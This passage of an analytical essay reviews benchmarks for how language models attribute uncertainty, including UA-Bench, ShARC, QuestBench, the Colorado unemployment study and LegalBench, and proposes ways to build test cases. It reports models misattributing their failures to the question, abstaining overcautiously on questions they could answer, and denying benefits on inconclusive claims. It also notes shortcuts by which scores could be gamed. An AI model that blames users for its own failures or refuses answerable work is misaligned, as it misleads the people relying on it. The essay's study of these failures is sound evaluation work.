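Final answers are a poor guide to whether a diagnosis was right. On TechQA, the six models chose the correct remedy in only 40% to 48% of cases, yet the answers written after taking the chosen step scored 0.73 to 0.80 out of 1. One reason is that the researchers had both the tested model and GPT-4o write an answer and kept the better score. They did this to separate diagnosis from problem-solving, but it also means that a strong model could produce a high-scoring answer despite a wrong diagnosis.

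### UA-Bench: the model's own failures as the standard

Ren and colleagues fix only half of their labels in advance. "Data uncertainty" is a property of the question, so it is the same for every model, while "model uncertainty" applies only when the model being tested fails on an answerable question. This avoids penalizing a strong model for a weaker model's limits.

The benchmark has 3,505 questions, which Ren and colleagues took from six datasets:

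| Group | Dataset | Questions | Content | Answerable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | GAIA | 165 | Questions that usually need a web search | Yes |
| Knowledge | MuSiQue | 1,000 | Questions that require linking several facts | Yes |
| Knowledge | SelfAware | 1,032 | Commonsense questions without an objective answer | No |
| Mathematics | OlympiadBench-math | 674 | Olympiad-level problems | Yes |
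| Mathematics | GSM8K-MiP | 582 | Versions of GSM8K problems with a premise missing | No |
| Mathematics | MATH-MiP | 52 | Versions of MATH problems with a premise missing | No |

Models had no tools or documents. The prompt told them to reason step by step and finish with exactly one of three outputs. They were to give an answer if they were very confident of it, or "model uncertain" if they believed a unique answer existed but weren't confident of producing it without tools. They were to output "data uncertain" if the question was so underspecified or ambiguous that no amount of knowledge or reasoning could settle it. A simple program read the label, and a language model judged only whether answers were correct.

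Each label has its own F1 score. Let *a* be the share of unanswerable questions that the model labels "data uncertain", and *b* the share of its failures on answerable questions that it gives the same label. Then:

Precision = a / (a + b)

Recall = a

DU-F1 = 2a / (1 + a + b)

For the other label, let *c* be the share of failures that the model labels "model uncertain", and *d* the share of unanswerable questions that it labels this way:

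Precision = c / (c + d)

Recall = c

MU-F1 = 2c / (1 + c + d)

Ren and colleagues use shares instead of raw counts so that the score doesn't depend on how many failures a model has. They report the average of the two F1 scores as an overall measure. Here are the results for some of the 18 models, in percentages, with two baselines added at the bottom:

| Model | Knowledge: accuracy | DU-F1 | MU-F1 | Mathematics: accuracy | DU-F1 | MU-F1 |
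|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 78.2 | 66.6 | 38.1 | 82.3 | 80.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.3 | 74.2 | 67.4 | 62.5 | 82.5 | 86.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.3 | 72.0 | 29.0 | 89.8 | 57.6 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.4 | 69.8 | 4.0 | 53.9 | 73.1 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 73.2 | 53.2 | 78.9 | 70.4 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 14.4 | 67.9 | 40.5 | 80.0 | 68.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 mini, thinking | 2.4 | 69.8 | 48.9 | 76.6 | 60.2 | 89.5 |
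| Always "data uncertain" | 0 | 66.7 | 0 | 0 | 66.7 | 0 |
| Coin flip between the two labels | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Models that solved more problems weren't reliably better at explaining their failures. GPT-4o solved 38% of the olympiad problems and had an MU-F1 of 80.6, while Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model, solved 72% and had an MU-F1 of 23.3. These scores are only roughly comparable, because each model's MU-F1 is calculated from a different set of failures. GPT-4o failed on about 417 olympiad problems, while Gemini 3 Flash failed on about 69, presumably the hardest ones.

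In "thinking" mode, a model reasons at length before it answers. Qwen3-235B's thinking version solved slightly more of the olympiad problems than the ordinary version did, but its MU-F1 was 0.0, compared with 84.8 for the ordinary version. It failed on about 135 problems and never gave the label "model uncertain". The ordinary version gave that label to at least 74% of its roughly 142 failures. Ren and colleagues suggest that training for strong reasoning teaches a model to expect every problem to have a solution.

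The other Qwen3 models support a weaker version of this. On mathematics, MU-F1 was lower in the thinking version at all five sizes. On knowledge questions, it was higher at three of the five, rising from 4.0 to 35.6 for Qwen3-8B. GPT-5 mini, which also thinks before answering, had the best mathematics MU-F1 of all 18 models.

Another possible cause is that some responses hit a length limit before reaching a conclusion. The thinking version of Qwen3-4B solved only 35.5% of the olympiad problems, about half as many as the ordinary version, although longer reasoning usually improves results. Cut-off responses would produce this drop and would also lower MU-F1, because the scoring rules apparently treat a response without a readable label as an attempted answer. An evaluator should count the cut-off responses before drawing conclusions from a score of 0.0.

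### Do models blame the question?

Ren and colleagues conclude that thinking models tend to blame their failures on ambiguity or missing information in the question. Their examples show models doing this. One problem is to count the ways to place 2,500 kings on a 100 × 100 chessboard under certain conditions. The answer is 2, but a model that couldn't derive it objected that the quantity had no closed form and answered "data uncertain". The question about the joke on Wikipedia's "Dragon" page got a similar excuse.

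The scores don't show how often a model blames the question for its own failure. A model could get a DU-F1 of 68.1, as the thinking version of Qwen3-235B did on mathematics, by catching 52% of the flawed problems and never blaming the question for its own failures, or by catching every flawed problem and blaming the question for 94% of its own failures. An MU-F1 of zero doesn't distinguish these cases, because a model that never admits its limits may be blaming the question or giving confident wrong answers. Publishing *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* separately would show which case applies.

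ConfuseBench gives more direct evidence that models attribute uncertainty to the wrong source, but only because the models it tests can't answer and must choose more reasoning, fault the question, or fault the documents. It is therefore fairly well established that models sometimes blame the question for their own failures, but how often they do so in ordinary use is unknown.

Models also make the opposite mistake, attributing their uncertainty to their own limits when the question is missing information. One UA-Bench problem gives Marissa's hourly output of chocolates as a fraction of what Ruiz makes in two hours, then asks for their combined total over a 12-hour day, but omits how much Ruiz makes. Models often introduced symbols for the missing quantities and then reported that they were unable to work them out. A help-desk model making the same mistake would call for a stronger model when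 it only needed to ask for the delivery date.

### What the UA-Bench scores can hide

A model that answers "data uncertain" every time has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its DU-F1 is 66.7. On knowledge questions, 14 of the 18 models scored within eight points of 66.7, and on mathematics half of the models scored below it. A DU-F1 of about 70 is therefore little evidence that a model can recognize a flawed question, although Ren and colleagues describe performance on data uncertainty as reasonable and contrast it with the weaker results on model uncertainty.

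A model that always gives the same label gets a low average of 33.3 across the two scores. But a model that abstained on every question and chose its label at random would average about 50. Eight of the 18 models fell below that on knowledge questions, and nine did on mathematics. This doesn't make them less useful than random guessing, because they also answer questions. Confident wrong answers lower a model's MU-F1, so the averages combine the ability to notice a problem with the ability to identify its cause. Scoring the cause only on questions where the model abstained would separate the two.

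A model can also be credited with a correct diagnosis for abstaining on a question it could have answered. A model that outputs "model uncertain" gives no answer, so that label can be correct only if the set of failures includes abstentions on answerable questions. When Ren and colleagues required GPT-5 mini to answer the GAIA questions, it got 21.2% right. When it could choose one of the two uncertainty labels instead, it answered only about 9% of the questions. It therefore abstained on at least 12% of the questions despite having answered them correctly when required to. If it chose "model uncertain" for any of these, it was credited with recognizing a limit it may not have had.

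Ren and colleagues report accuracy alongside the F1 scores, which reveals some of this overcaution. Accuracy on knowledge questions is lower when models may abstain, and they attribute this to more conservative responses, not reduced ability. That is plausible, and it is why an abstention shouldn't count as proof of inability. A better procedure would first require the model to answer every question, preferably several times, and then ask it to identify the source of any uncertainty. The label "model uncertain" would count as correct only on questions the model usually got wrong.

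A more basic problem is that every source dataset is either entirely answerable or entirely unanswerable. *UA-Bench Evaluation Code*, the project's software repository, stores each dataset in its own file, so the file name reveals the gold label. Models aren't given the file names, but the questions also differ in style. All the answerable mathematics problems are olympiad-level, while 582 of the 634 unanswerable ones derive from GSM8K, a collection of much easier problems. On these problems, a model could score perfectly on both labels by calling itself uncertain about every olympiad problem it can't solve and faulting every easy word problem, without detecting any missing premises. The knowledge questions have a similar split. The answerable ones require tracing a chain of obscure facts, while the unanswerable ones include questions like "What do people who are born deaf hear when they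 think?"

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, raise the same concern about tests that predict when a model will make something up. They argue that the reported success partly reflects cues in the questions rather than the model's awareness of what it knows, and that this success doesn't carry over to new kinds of questions. Nobody has shown that models use such a shortcut on UA-Bench, but its design can't rule that out. Deleting a necessary condition from some of the olympiad problems would help a lot, because solvable and unsolvable problems would then look alike.

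Ren and colleagues inspected 100 outputs from three models and found that the program had extracted every uncertainty label correctly and that the judge had misjudged one answer. They also compared their prompt with one that offered only a generic "I don't know". Accuracy was about the same with both prompts, as was the overall abstention rate on GAIA, so asking for a cause doesn't seem to make a model abstain more often. This is reassuring for anyone who wants to add a diagnosis to an existing abstention test, but it doesn't make the diagnosis more trustworthy.

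### Training a model to admit its limits

Ren and colleagues also tried to improve attribution with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce responses that earn higher rewards. They started with mathematics problems that had known answers. They used GPT-5 mini to rewrite some of them, either removing a necessary condition or making the problem extremely hard to solve without a computer. They then used GPT-4o mini to check whether each rewritten problem had a unique answer. The final training set contained 2,852 answerable problems, 554 with missing information and 1,594 very hard ones.

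A correct answer or a correct uncertainty label scored +1. Responding "model uncertain" to an answerable problem scored 0, and every other response scored −1. A model that couldn't solve an answerable problem therefore scored higher by saying so than by guessing wrongly or attributing its uncertainty to the question.

| Model | Knowledge: DU-F1 | MU-F1 | Mathematics: accuracy | DU-F1 | MU-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
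| Qwen3-4B, before training | 67.6 | 7.6 | 72.3 | 68.6 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on answerable problems only | 69.6 | 1.7 | 72.7 | 21.4 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on all three types | 69.0 | 20.7 | 73.4 | 68.5 | 53.5 |
| Qwen3-8B (thinking), before training | 60.8 | 35.6 | 77.7 | 47.4 | 18.7 |
| Qwen3-8B (thinking), trained on all three types | 71.2 | 54.1 | 77.9 | 66.2 | 60.8 |

Training on all three types more than doubled Qwen3-4B's MU-F1 on both groups of questions without reducing its accuracy. A model that always answered "model uncertain" would get a higher MU-F1 of 66.7, but its DU-F1 would be zero. The trained models' DU-F1 held steady or rose, so they do distinguish between the two labels to some extent.

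The second row may be the most informative because it compares one model before and after a single change in training. Ordinary reinforcement learning on answerable problems cut Qwen3-4B's mathematics DU-F1 from 68.6 to 21.4. By the formula above, the share of flawed mathematics problems that the model labeled correctly must have fallen from at least 52% to at most 24%. This is better support for the idea that practice on solvable problems teaches a model to expect a solution than the comparisons between thinking and ordinary versions are. However, it comes from only one small model, whose DU-F1 on knowledge questions didn't fall.

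Unlike the test labels, the training labels count a very hard problem as "model uncertain" even if the model being trained can solve it. The rewriting instructions also suggest recognizable ways of making a problem harder, such as raising a bound to a million or demanding a precise decimal, so a model might learn to apply the label to anything that looks like heavy computation. The improvement on knowledge questions, which don't look like heavy computation, suggests that the model learned something more general, but this could be just a greater readiness to say "model uncertain". Ren and colleagues acknowledge that automatic rewriting adds errors to the labels and that the scores are still far from perfect.

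### Mixed causes and disputed rules

Both benchmarks give each case a single cause. Ren and colleagues say they left out mixed cases to keep the evaluation rigorous, and give the example of a problem so hard that a model can't tell it is underspecified. Written rules often produce simpler mixtures. If the shoe shop's model has neither the delivery date nor the handbook, it should ask for the date and look up the handbook. A test that accepts only one label would mark one of those two correct causes wrong.

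Neither benchmark has a label for an interpretive dispute, such as whether shoes worn once indoors are "unused". The closest label in UA-Bench is "data uncertain", which would wrongly direct the model to ask the customer for clarification. That label already fits some of the benchmark's own questions badly, such as what people born deaf hear when they think, which no clarification from the user can answer.

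In ConfuseBench, the gap is built into the mathematics. Liu and colleagues define uncertainty from limited capability, missing knowledge and ambiguity as three entropies:

U_c = H(y | x, d, c, θ)

U_k = H(y | x, c, θ*)

U_a = H(y | x, d, θ*)

Here x is the question, y the answer, d the documents, c the clarification, θ the model being tested and θ* an ideal model. The first quantity is the uncertainty the tested model still has when given both the documents and the clarification. The other two are the uncertainty an ideal model would have without the documents or without the clarification. The proof assumes that an ideal model with both is certain of the correct answer, so that H(y | x, d, c, θ*) = 0. In an interpretive dispute, that quantity is above zero, because even an ideal reader with the whole policy and a perfectly clear question would be unsure how an authorized person would rule.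 The definitions have no term for this remaining uncertainty, so they would classify the tested model's doubt as limited capability, and the remedy would be to think harder.

The follow-up procedure would fail in a different way. A sensible follow-up question here is "Does wearing shoes indoors count as use?" If a model is given "yes" as a possible answer, it can easily produce "no" as another. The procedure would therefore treat the answer as depending on the user's intentions and put the question to the customer who wants the refund.

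## Creating cases in which a fact is missing

An evaluator can start with a case that the rule settles and delete one fact from it. The two versions then share a rule, a topic and nearly all their wording, which avoids the differences in style that weaken UA-Bench.

The procedure has four steps:

1. List every fact the rule requires, including those in its exceptions, and note how they combine.
2. Write a complete case, and have someone who knows the rule confirm that it has one answer.
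3. Delete one fact.
4. Put each possible value of that fact back in turn. If the answer changes, the fact is decisive. If it doesn't, delete a different one.

Suppose the shoe shop gives a refund if the shoes are faulty, or if they are unused and arrived within the last 30 days. The delivery date looks essential, but whether it matters depends on the other facts. Erwin, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Few-shot Policy (de)composition in Conversational Question Answering*, handle such rules with a logic that has three values, ranked from false through maybe to true. "And" takes the lower of two values and "or" takes the higher. With the date unknown, the shop's rule gives:

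| Faulty? | Unused? | Within 30 days? | Refund due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Maybe | Maybe |
| Yes | Yes | Maybe | Yes |
| No | No | Maybe | No |

Only the first row is a case with a missing fact. The other two are good controls, because a model that asks for the date whenever the date is absent will get them wrong.

This logic can also return "maybe" when the answer is certain. If one clause grants the refund within 30 days and another grants it after 30 days, the refund is granted whatever the date. But without the date, each clause alone evaluates to "maybe", and so does the combination. Trying actual dates, as in step 4, avoids the error.

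Deleting a fact from a story takes more care than deleting it from a list. The instructions in *PROSE* (2026), a project on bias toward guilty verdicts in AI predictions of court judgments, usefully require that the remaining facts not imply the deleted one and that the editor not replace it with a denial. An editor who removes the delivery date should also remove a remark that the parcel came last Tuesday, and shouldn't write that the shop has no record of a delivery, which would be a new fact. The instructions also require a record of the deleted words and of why nothing left in the case can replace them. That record can serve as the gold label for what the model should ask.

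### ShARC: a question as the correct answer

*Interpretation of Natural Language Rules in Conversational Machine Reading* (Saeidi, Bartolo and colleagues, 2018) introduced ShARC, a dataset built from 948 rule texts from government websites. Given a rule, a user's question and sometimes a description of the user's situation, a model must answer "yes", "no" or "irrelevant", or ask a follow-up question. Under one rule, people who work for an employer outside the European Economic Area must keep paying National Insurance, a British social-security contribution, for their first 52 weeks abroad. If a user says only that they work for a Canadian employer, the model should ask whether they have been abroad for 52 weeks or less.

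To build the dataset, one annotator wrote a deliberately incomplete question about each rule. Another played the assistant and asked for the facts the rule required, while a program replied "yes" or "no" at random. Other annotators filled in the replies the program hadn't given, which produced a tree of every possible conversation. Finally, annotators turned some of the questions and replies into a short description of a user, so Saeidi and colleagues knew which facts each description supplied and which it left out. When both replies to a follow-up question led to the same answer, they cut that branch and had it redone, much the same check as in step 4. The dataset has 32,436 items.

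ShARC is an early test of whether a model can identify a missing fact. When the rule and the known facts don't yet give an answer, the model has to recognize this and ask a follow-up question about the fact that would. The scoring measures this ability only roughly. It checks whether the model was right to ask, then measures how many words and phrases its question shares with the reference question. As a result, a good question can score badly if it is worded differently, and one about the wrong fact can still score well if it repeats enough of the rule's wording.

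Some gold labels also assume facts that nobody stated. Erwin and colleagues inspected 160 of their system's errors on ShARC and judged that 36% were borderline cases in which the response could count as correct. Several involved a tax exemption for goods sold to charities. The system asked whether the buyer was an eligible charity, and this was scored as an error every time because the reference answer assumed that it was. An evaluator who reuses ShARC should run step 4 on the items again, or the test will penalize models for asking about missing facts.

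ShARC leaves out the other two causes of uncertainty almost entirely. The model always receives a rule text. When that text is the wrong one, the expected response is "irrelevant", and the model gets no credit for looking up the right rule. Each branch of the tree needs a "yes" or "no", so the tree cannot represent a condition on which competent readers disagree.

### QuestBench: choosing the fact to ask for

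Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, avoid the problem of wording by having the model choose its question from a list. They also define a missing fact precisely. A problem consists of variables, the values each can take, constraints that connect them, some known values and a target to work out. It is underspecified if the target doesn't follow from the constraints and known values. For example, if Janet had some eggs and ate one, the number left is:

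y = x₀ − x₁, with x₁ = 1

Finding y requires knowing x₀, the starting number. QuestBench uses only problems that become solvable once one missing value is given. An ambiguous question, by contrast, translates into several problems, each of which may be solvable.

The logic items show how to remove a fact automatically. Each has rules about an imaginary person called Alice, such as "if Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn", and a question about whether she has some other trait. A program searches backward from that trait for sets of facts that would prove it true and sets that would prove it false. It then finds a pair of sets that differ on a single fact, removes that fact and checks that the rest doesn't already settle the question. The researchers built the other items from planning puzzles about stacking blocks and from school mathematics problems.

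The table shows how often four models chose a correct question when prompted without examples.

| Model | Logic | Planning | Math word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 49.9% | 42.3% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37.4% | 47.3% | 84.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.1% | 7.5% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 24.5% | 86.8% |

A simple search program that looked ten steps back found a correct question for 99.8% of the logic problems, so the task was possible. An inability to solve the complete problems doesn't explain the low scores either, since GPT-4o solved at least one completed version of each of the 1,150 logic problems. However, the answers were only true or false, so some of these successes may have been lucky guesses.

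In a separate test, Li and colleagues mixed complete and incomplete problems and told models to reply "not sure" when something was missing. Of the planning problems, 41.8% had a gap, but GPT-4o replied "not sure" to 0.7% of the full set and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 4.6%. Models' success at noticing a gap was only weakly correlated with their success at identifying what was missing, with a rank correlation between 0.09 and 0.29 depending on the type of problem. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the weak correlation is a good reason to score noticing and identifying separately.

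QuestBench is cleaner than real rules because its constraints are exact and its list of options shows the model which facts might matter. A help-desk model, by contrast, has to work out for itself that the delivery date is worth asking about.

### The Colorado unemployment study

In *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) applied fact removal to unemployment claims, where a premature decision does harm. The Stanford University researchers worked with the Colorado Department of Labor and Employment, which gave them the guidance it uses to train the officials who decide these claims. They wrote 250 questions about matters such as resignations, dismissals for misconduct and availability for work. In 56% of the questions, they withheld between one and four critical facts, so the correct response was "inconclusive". The rest supplied everything needed for a decision.

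The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT 5.2 and NotebookLM, Google's tool for answering questions about uploaded documents. Every system received the same statutes, regulations and official guidance through retrieval, which finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. Wrong answers were therefore unlikely to result from not knowing the rules. The researchers then repeated the test on three of the systems with stronger instructions to check each statutory requirement, assume no unstated facts and answer "inconclusive" when critical information was missing.

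| System | Instructions | All cases | Complete | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Standard | 42% | 84% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 | Standard | 48% | 90% | 15% |
| GPT 5.2 | Standard | 54% | 85% | 30% |
| NotebookLM | Standard | 44% | 90% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Stronger | 64% | 90% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 | Stronger | 75% | 88% | 65% |
| GPT 5.2 | Stronger | 80% | 68% | 90% |
| SPEC, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Checklist | 89% | 89% | 89% |
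| Always "inconclusive" | None | 56% | 0% | 100% |

With standard instructions, the four systems were right in an average of 15% of the inconclusive cases, and none matched the overall score of a program that always answers "inconclusive". Claude Sonnet 4.5 denied benefits in 94 of the 139 inconclusive cases, although none of these contained a disqualifying fact. The systems noticed gaps more easily when more facts were missing. GPT 5.2 was right in 70% of cases that lacked four facts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM were right in only 7% of cases that lacked one.

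The 15% figure probably makes the systems look worse at detecting missing facts than they are. The standard prompt asked for a "clear determination" and didn't mention that a case might be undecidable, so a model could detect a gap and still give a decision. The figure does show what happens when an agency gives a model the rules and simply asks for a decision, which seems a likely way to use one.

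Stronger instructions helped, but GPT 5.2 overcorrected. Its accuracy on inconclusive cases rose from 30% to 90%, while its accuracy on complete cases fell from 85% to 68%. Adding established techniques for improving reasoning had the opposite effect. When Afane and colleagues added step-by-step reasoning to the stronger instructions, GPT 5.2 scored 87% on complete cases but only 57% on inconclusive ones. All five techniques they tried gave GPT 5.2 a lower overall score than the stronger instructions alone, although they describe such techniques as bringing marginal improvements.

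### SPEC: a checklist before the decision

Afane and colleagues' own method, SPEC (Structured Prompting for Evidence Checklists), makes the system look for gaps before it decides anything. A planning model first writes instructions tailored to the question. The system then works through these steps:

1. It retrieves the relevant statutes, guidance and case law as whole passages, without drawing conclusions.
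2. One agent turns them into a checklist of statutory requirements, factors to consider and principles from case law. It doesn't assess the claim.
3. A second agent compares the checklist with the facts. It marks an item "satisfied" and quotes the supporting words, or marks it "unaddressed" and judges whether the gap could change the outcome.
4. A third agent reviews this work. It can overturn a "satisfied" mark, or decide that a supposedly missing fact follows from the others.
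5. If no critical gap remains, the system decides the claim. Otherwise it answers "inconclusive" and lists the information it needs.

The agents accept stated facts without demanding proof, but they don't assume something didn't happen just because it isn't mentioned. If the worker and the employer contradict each other on a point that decides the claim, that also counts as a missing fact.

SPEC scored 89% overall, compared with 64% for the same model with the stronger instructions. Some of that difference comes from dividing the checking among three agents and using tailored instructions. The score fell to 78% when one agent did all the checking and to 84% when the instructions were fixed. SPEC's behavior also depends on the model that runs it, with Gemini 3 tending more toward deciding and GPT 5.2 more toward deferring.

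As in AbstentionBench, a system gets full credit for deferring even if it requests the wrong fact. Since SPEC already lists what it needs, an evaluator could compare that list with the facts the researchers removed. This would turn the Colorado questions into a test of source attribution with fairly little work.

The mix of cases also affects how impressive SPEC's 89% accuracy is. Afane and colleagues cite a study in which officials sought more facts in 87% of real claims, and suggest that SPEC's advantage would be larger in practice. Its advantage would be larger over the standard prompts, but not over GPT 5.2 with stronger instructions. If 87% of cases were inconclusive, GPT 5.2's accuracy would be 0.87 × 0.90 + 0.13 × 0.68, or about 87%, and its gap to SPEC would shrink from nine points to two. Always answering "inconclusive" would also score 87%. Evaluators should therefore report accuracy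 separately for complete and inconclusive cases.

### Hiding the gap

The wording of a question can reveal that something is missing. *GRACE* (Xu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in a dataset of 1,915 questions that an AI model wrote from Canadian federal legislation, 334 of which leave out something crucial. The researchers instructed the model not to reveal the omission, for example by asking which critical fact is missing, and recommended questions like "Determine whether the Minister's direction is valid and enforceable against Arthur." A second model then wrote the reference answers without being told which type of question it had, although its instructions warned that some questions couldn't be resolved.

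GRACE is a good guide to wording, but its labels can't be used as they are. The second model marks a question "insufficient" if it lacks a required fact, but also if it lacks a definition, a threshold or another legal text. The last three are gaps in knowledge of the rules, which asking Arthur won't fill. Xu and colleagues also split very long statutes into parts, so a definition may be missing only because it was in another part. The reference answers specify what is missing, so an evaluator could sort the questions by cause. Someone with legal training should check the result, because an AI judge reviewed only a sample of the dataset and the planned expert review wasn't finished in time. The dataset also has no matching complete versions of the incomplete questions.

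*LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns each of 432 Chinese civil judgments into two conversations between a client and a lawyer, one complete and one incomplete, with the same number of turns. Two legal experts removed leftover clues from the incomplete versions and checked them against the court's reasoning to confirm that they no longer supported a definite conclusion. Even the best of the ten models tested, Claude Opus 5, had an average F1 of only 0.72 at distinguishing complete from incomplete conversations. When required to ask for missing details, it asked at least one suitable question in only 74% of cases, even with two attempts.

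LexPilot also checks that the missing facts matter. Models predicted the court's verdicts from the incomplete conversations, and the researchers scored the predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.43 without clarification and 0.56 after an exchange that recovered the missing facts, but only 0.39 after an exchange that didn't.

### How these cases go wrong

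Even after a careful deletion, a reader may be able to work out the missing fact from what remains. The customer's message may no longer give the delivery date but still mention that the shoes came on the day of a well-known storm. Checking each sentence separately can miss this, because two details that are harmless alone can together imply the answer. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) makes a similar point about fact-checking, where sufficiency can depend on the evidence as a whole. The reviewer should therefore read the whole case and try to answer it.

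A case may also lack two facts when its label lists only one. *Thomson* (2026) describes a test in which a goat injures two farmhands, and the query omits both who owns the goat and which state's law applies. If the label lists only ownership, a model that asks about the state will unfairly lose credit for finding a real gap. Restoring the listed fact and checking whether the case now has an answer will reveal whether another fact is missing. Cases with several gaps are still useful if the label lists them all.

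Unintended gaps are common because a strict reader can almost always find another missing fact. The Colorado systems often asked whether a claimant was available for work or had earned enough to qualify, which officials check in every claim. Under the stronger instructions, they were to assume that the claimant met both requirements unless the question said otherwise. Every version of a case should state such background assumptions, so that they don't become a clue to which version is incomplete.

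Details that people without relevant training tend to leave out are good candidates for deletion, because other omissions can look unnatural. If a customer gives the order number, the shoe size and the courier's name but not the date, a model may detect the gap simply because the message reads oddly. In a pilot study for LexPilot, students read about a real lawsuit for two minutes and then described it from memory as if asking for legal advice. Students without legal training included 68% of the key details, compared with 87% for law students.

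The finished cases are also worth testing on people. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, using 24 questions from QuestBench and AbstentionBench that they had first screened for naturalness. Participants recognized unanswerable questions more often than chance, but on the mathematics problems they were better at recognizing answerable ones. If most readers don't notice that a fact is missing, the evaluator needs to find out whether the gap is subtle or the readers filled it with a reasonable assumption.

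The hardest failure to spot is a case that no added fact can settle because the rule's standard is vague. Afane and colleagues describe a worker who resigned within a week of a permanent pay cut from $35 to $25 an hour, which the employer attributed to budget constraints. The usual rate in the area was $32 to $38. Under the Colorado guidance, the worker's eligibility depends partly on whether the cut was "unreasonable". Officials must consider the economy, the employer's finances, whether the cut applied to everyone in the same kind of job, and whether similar workers accepted it.

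Some of those facts are missing, so asking for them is correct at first. But suppose the answers show that everyone took the same cut, half of them accepted it, and the employer was losing money but not close to bankruptcy. Two experienced officials could still disagree, because the guidance lists what to consider but not how much weight each factor has. The original case therefore also involves a dispute over interpretation. SPEC has no separate response for this and decides the claim once the checklist contains no critical gaps. If an evaluator labels the original case only as a missing fact, a model can earn full credit by repeatedly asking the worker for details that won't settle what "unreasonable" means.

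## Creating cases in which the model does not know the rule

To test for missing rule knowledge, an evaluator can give the model all the facts of a case and ask about it twice, once with the rule text and once without it. Suppose the shoe shop's handbook defines "unused" as worn indoors for no more than two hours, and a customer wore a pair indoors for three. Without the handbook, the model wrongly says the shop owes a refund. If it answers correctly after reading the definition, missing rule knowledge probably caused the error. If it still answers incorrectly, either it failed to apply the definition or the problem lies in the rule itself.

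| Without the rule | With the rule | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Missing rule knowledge |
| Wrong | Wrong | Capability failure, an interpretive dispute, incomplete rule text or a faulty gold label |
| Right | Right | The model remembered the rule or guessed |
| Right | Wrong | A lucky guess, or text that the model misread |

Lucky guesses can distort the results in every row. If a model doesn't know the rules for 100 yes-or-no cases but could apply them perfectly, it will guess about 50 correctly without them, so only about half of the cases will show the expected change from wrong to right. If a model can't use the rules at all and guesses both times, about 25 of its answers will still change from wrong to right, and the evaluator will wrongly label those cases as missing rule knowledge. About 25 others will change from right to wrong, which is a sign that the model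 may be guessing. Asking each question several times, or offering more than two possible answers, reduces the problem.

Memory makes these cases harder to create, because a model may still know a rule that the evaluator has deleted from the prompt. If it learned a tax law in training, for example, it may be able to answer a case that the evaluator labels "missing rule knowledge." It may also remember the rule wrongly and apply the false version with confidence.

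### Recalling a rule and applying it

*LegalBench* (2023), a collection of 162 legal tasks, tests recalling a rule separately from applying it. In its rule-recall tasks, the model must state the law itself, such as the four requirements for certifying a class action. In its rule-conclusion tasks, the model gets a rule and some facts and must state the outcome. GPT-4 averaged 59.2% on recall and 89.9% on conclusions. These scores don't show whether GPT-4 failed to recall a rule that it could have applied, because the recall tasks cover matters such as citizenship requirements and judicial ethics, while the conclusion tasks cover others, such as hearsay and trademarks.

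A smaller experiment in the same paper did test the same cases with two prompts. One only named the rule, such as by asking whether "diversity jurisdiction" existed. The other explained the rule, which in this example is that the opposing parties must come from different states and more than $75,000 must be at stake. The explanation helped GPT-3.5 considerably on some tasks, including two on diversity jurisdiction, but made little difference or lowered performance on others. The paper suggests that the effect varied because some rules appear less often in training data and some cases were too hard for the model even with the rule.

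A prompt that supplies "the rule" can also leave part of it out. Hearsay is usually defined as an out-of-court statement introduced to prove that what it asserts is true. GPT-4 was right on 97% of standard hearsay cases but on only 75% of those in which a person communicated without words, for example by pointing. The usual definition doesn't explain that pointing can count as a statement, so a model given only this definition may still not know the full rule. GPT-4 did worse, at 45%, on cases in which the statement was introduced for some purpose other than proving its content. The definition covers that condition, so those errors look more like capability failures.

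These scores are out of date, but the distinction still matters for labeling. An evaluator should give the model every definition and exception the answer requires before attributing an error to poor reasoning.

### Real laws, supplied and withheld

Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023), in *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?*, ran the comparison on SARA, a set of hand-written cases about nine sections of US tax law. GPT-3 had to decide whether a conclusion followed in each of 100 test cases, half with the answer yes and half with the answer no. The table gives its accuracy, with a margin of error of about eight points.

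| Prompt | With the statute | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 71% | 38% |
| No examples, step-by-step reasoning | 65% | 49% |
| Four similar cases with answers | 48% | 53% |
| Four similar cases, step-by-step reasoning | 60% | 48% |
| Ten cases with worked reasoning | 57% | 57% |

The gap in knowledge in the first row is smaller than it appears. Because 38% is worse than guessing, the gain over chance is only 21 points, not 33. The totals also don't show how individual answers changed. The statute may have corrected 33 answers and spoiled none, or corrected 50 and spoiled 17.

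In the last row, the statute made no difference. GPT-3 more likely failed to use the text than already knew the law, because its 57% accuracy is close to chance. A small gap between the two conditions is evidence of knowledge only when accuracy is high in both.

Blair-Stanek and colleagues also tested GPT-3's memory directly. They showed it 530 sections from across the US Code without their numbers, and it identified the exact section 13% of the time, compared with eight of the nine tax sections in SARA. When they gave it section numbers and asked for the text, it never recited a section exactly, though it always produced something in the style of a statute.

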